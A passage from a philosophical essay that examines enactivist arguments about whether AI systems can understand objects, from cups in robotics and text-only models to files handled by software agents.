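They do describe one ability closely tied to acting. When many animals move, a copy of the motor command, or a prediction of its effects, goes to the sensory parts of the brain, which discount the changes the movement caused. This helps an animal tell a cup it has knocked from a cup that something else has moved. A system that only watches has no such changes to discount. It would need this ability if it had a body, but that does not show that it misunderstood cups before.

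The premise that the system has never acted is true of fewer and fewer systems. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit described language models as similar to agents that perceive and act to reduce prediction errors, except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. He gave reasons to expect that the loop might close. Many models now write code, run it, read the error message and try again, which is at least a simple loop of this kind.

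An enactivist can object that running code is the wrong kind of action. Rafiee and Sutton write that sensorimotor contingencies depend on a body's joints, muscles and sense organs, and that the body is what makes perception possible. They criticize many robots on similar grounds, because the robot's body only carries out decisions that software has already made. But the argument from action then depends on a further premise about which actions count, and its defenders have to explain why pushing an object counts and running a command does not.

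### The argument from autonomy

The other enactive argument would apply even to a robot with perfect hands and years of practice:

1. A system fully understands an object only if the object can matter to it, by a standard that is the system's own.
2. Only a system that maintains itself has such a standard.
3. AI systems do not maintain themselves, and their standards come from people.
4. Therefore, no AI system fully understands an object.

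Rafiee and Sutton make the argument more precise by asking whether a system can evaluate its own behavior and, separately, where its criteria come from. A program that learns from labeled pictures does not evaluate itself, and people supply the labels. A controller that steers an arm towards a target can measure the arm's distance from the target at each moment. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, can do more because it judges an action by its later consequences. It could learn that moving a book aside is worthwhile because the cup behind it then comes within reach.

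For this reason, Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning captures part of the enactive view, but not all of it, because designers still choose the reward. They discuss systems that reward themselves for learning something new or set some of their own goals, but think no system has achieved full autonomy. They rank language models low because these models learn by imitating human text. That no longer describes models well when companies also train them by rewarding them when they succeed at tasks.

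An object probably does not have to matter to an agent to be one lasting thing for it, since needs do not determine where a cup's edges are. Rafiee and Sutton offer a better reason for the premise, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so an agent must have goals and needs to determine which similarities count. But other objectives can also determine that. Learning to predict text was enough to make Claude treat many different descriptions as descriptions of one bridge.

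A defender might answer that "fully understands" means that the object matters. The premise would then be true by definition, but a system that did not meet that definition might still keep track of cups perfectly.

Ma and Narayanan deny that only self-maintenance can provide a standard. They see survival as just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and argue that a sufficiently complex digital goal could also provide a standard. This leaves out the bodily regulation that Pezzulo and colleagues describe. An animal's brain regulates the body's energy and temperature, infers states such as hunger and fatigue, and prepares for needs before they arise, so signals of good and bad come from the animal's own workings. An animal dies if it never finds food, whereas a chess program keeps running even if it loses every game.

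This difference is real, but it doesn't depend on who set the standard. Evolution gave animals their need for food, and if an inherited need can be the animal's own, then a goal may belong to a robot even though an engineer supplied it. The defender has to rely on the fact that failure destroys the animal, which would make a robot that had to find its own electricity a harder case than a chess program. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its skills.

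Engineers might also build a standard into the way a system works. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that an artificial agent could have an intrinsic norm if it always acted to minimize its "expected free energy". Roughly, the agent favors actions that should lead to the outcomes it is set up to prefer and reduce its uncertainty about the world. The main objection, which the article raises, is that such an agent might only be a *model* of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Real autonomy might require a material body.

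A standard of correctness may need much less than this. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the view that a model's internal states have functions because training selects them for their effects. If a state's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, the model makes an error when the Brooklyn Bridge activates it. An enactivist can fairly reply that the error doesn't matter to the model, but in doing so concedes that the model can represent a thing rightly or wrongly without having anything at stake.

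### Meaning as part of a practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy that all these attempts are mistaken about where meaning comes from. For Wittgenstein, words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, in which people can correct one another. Fenoglio adds Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. On this account, a language model produces sentences, but people decide whether the sentences are correct and bear the consequences of relying on them. A better world model would only give people more elaborate output to interpret.

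One objection is that systems such as V-JEPA, which discard unpredictable detail, keep only what is relevant to a task, much as people do. Fenoglio replies that in the architecture Yann LeCun proposes for such models, a designer fixes the task and therefore what counts as relevant. In a human practice, participants can dispute and revise what matters, and they have to answer for their decisions.

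Fenoglio's argument does not support giving AI a body, because embodied skill, like a world model, would change only the machine and could not give it a place in a practice. No test of a system's behavior could show that it had such a place. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give one to an artificial system.

The argument explains well why a model that says "I promise" has not thereby promised anything. It is less convincing as a reason to deny that AI systems can have objects. Chicks go to the screen that hides their companion object, though they neither make assertions nor answer challenges. If something can be an object for a chick, then an agent can have objects without taking part in any practice of giving reasons. Convention partly determines whether a broken and mended cup is the same cup, but not whether the cup is still behind the book.

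### Four kinds of system

The arguments give different results for different systems.

| System | Has it acted? | What it could understand about a cup | What an enactivist can still deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that has only read text | Only by producing text | What cups are for, and where a cup is in a story | That it can single out a cup it perceives |
| A model that reads another robot's logs | No | How cups respond to that robot's movements | That it grasps the effects of *its own* actions |
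| An agent in a simulated body | Yes | How simulated cups respond to it | That it has a real body or anything at stake |
| A software agent that works with files | Yes, by giving commands | Very little beyond what it has read | That commands are the right kind of action |

In a thought experiment, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare a text-only model to a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and impersonates one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, because it has never had access to anything the words describe. The example is less persuasive for a model trained on a lot of text about bears. Van Duijn and colleagues report that researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid drawn with text characters. GPT-3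 then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had evidently learned how the directions relate to one another. Such a model could keep track of a cup in a story, but without senses it could not pick out the cup on someone's table.

A system that learns from another robot's logs is a passive learner, but those who think it can understand objects can point to an old puzzle that Chalmers mentions in a note. The puzzle concerns a being that has just come into existence and is exactly like someone who once had senses and lost them. Some philosophers deny that this being could think, because it lacks the right history. A company can easily produce a similar case with software by copying an experienced robot's network into a new robot that has never moved. Both robots would do the same with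 the next cup, so it is hard to see what the original understands about cups that the copy does not.

An agent in a simulated body meets every condition of the argument from action, unless the argument requires a physical body. When the agent leans to one side, its view of a simulated cup changes, and when it pushes the cup, the cup moves. Ma and Narayanan accept that this kind of embodiment is enough for intelligence. Rafiee and Sutton object that simulation lacks the full variability of real interaction. That is a good reason to expect the agent to have trouble with real cups, but simulated cups can still be bounded, lasting things for the agent, and it can encounter the same one again.

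### Whether files are objects for a software agent

Rafiee and Sutton end by asking, without answering, whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied. Ma and Narayanan imagine such an agent. It runs on a server, reads and edits files as a form of memory, writes its own tools and earns money online by selling small programs. A person helps it with tasks such as transferring payments, but every idea comes from the agent. If an agent has objects because of what it does and how its input changes as a result, files are the obvious candidates for this agent's objects.

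Like the tomato, a long file has parts that are out of view. An agent that has read lines 1 to 50 has good reason to expect that moving down will bring up line 51. Laflaquière and Hemion defined an object as a set of sensory states that an agent's movements reliably connect, and a file fits this definition well. The same steps lead from one passage to the next whichever folder the file is in, and they stop working at the end of the file, which gives it a boundary. The file also persists while it is closed. An agent that saves its notes, works on something else and then reopens them is treating the file as something that continued to exist.

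Files meet O'Regan and Noë's requirement of bodiliness if issuing a command counts as moving. They usually fail the requirement of grabbiness, because a change in a file doesn't draw the agent's attention unless another program reports it. In this respect, a file on a disk is more like the book in the next room than the book on the table, so the agent doesn't perceive the file, in O'Regan and Noë's sense, until opening it.

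Identity is the most interesting test, because two files can have the same contents. Laflaquière and Hemion's definition would count them as one object, as Le Hir and colleagues' program did with identical shapes. A software agent can use their locations to tell them apart, but this can fail, because on many computers two names in different folders can lead either to separate copies or to a single file. The agent can find out which by adding a line to the file under one name and then checking under the other. If the line appears there, there is only one file. This is the same kind of intervention as lifting a cup to see whether the saucer comes with it, and an agent that used the result correctly from then on would be keeping track of particular things.

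On the sensorimotor strand of enactivism, files can be objects for a software agent if commands count as actions. An enactivist could deny that they do, because a command involves no muscles or posture. But O'Regan and Noë were willing to count shifts of attention, which involve no muscles either, although they still tied seeing to the effects of bodily movement. The requirement that actions involve muscles or posture seems to describe how animals come to have objects, and it is not clear why every agent would have to meet it.

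On the autonomy strand, by contrast, files are objects for the user, and the agent deals with them on the user's behalf. If the agent deletes the wrong file, its user may lose a year's work, but the agent loses nothing it needs to continue operating. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly say that such feedback comes without physical stakes. An agent whose own memory or program was in those files would have more to lose, but only if its continued operation mattered to *it*, which is the point in dispute.

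It would also be difficult to show that the agent had learned any of this by acting. Language models are trained on many manuals about files, so an agent may have learned that a closed file continues to exist before it ever opens one. Van Duijn and colleagues grant that an agent that deletes a file and can no longer open it receives feedback on its use of the words "file" and "delete". But this feedback arrives mostly as text, and it changes the network only if developers train it further on records of the agent's work. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what it acts on.

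An agent that understood files perfectly might still know little about cups. Copying a file uses up no material, and a file doesn't fall when its folder disappears or spill when the agent moves it. The agent could recognize files as bounded, lasting things when it encountered them again, and still have to learn from another source that a cup of tea should stay upright.
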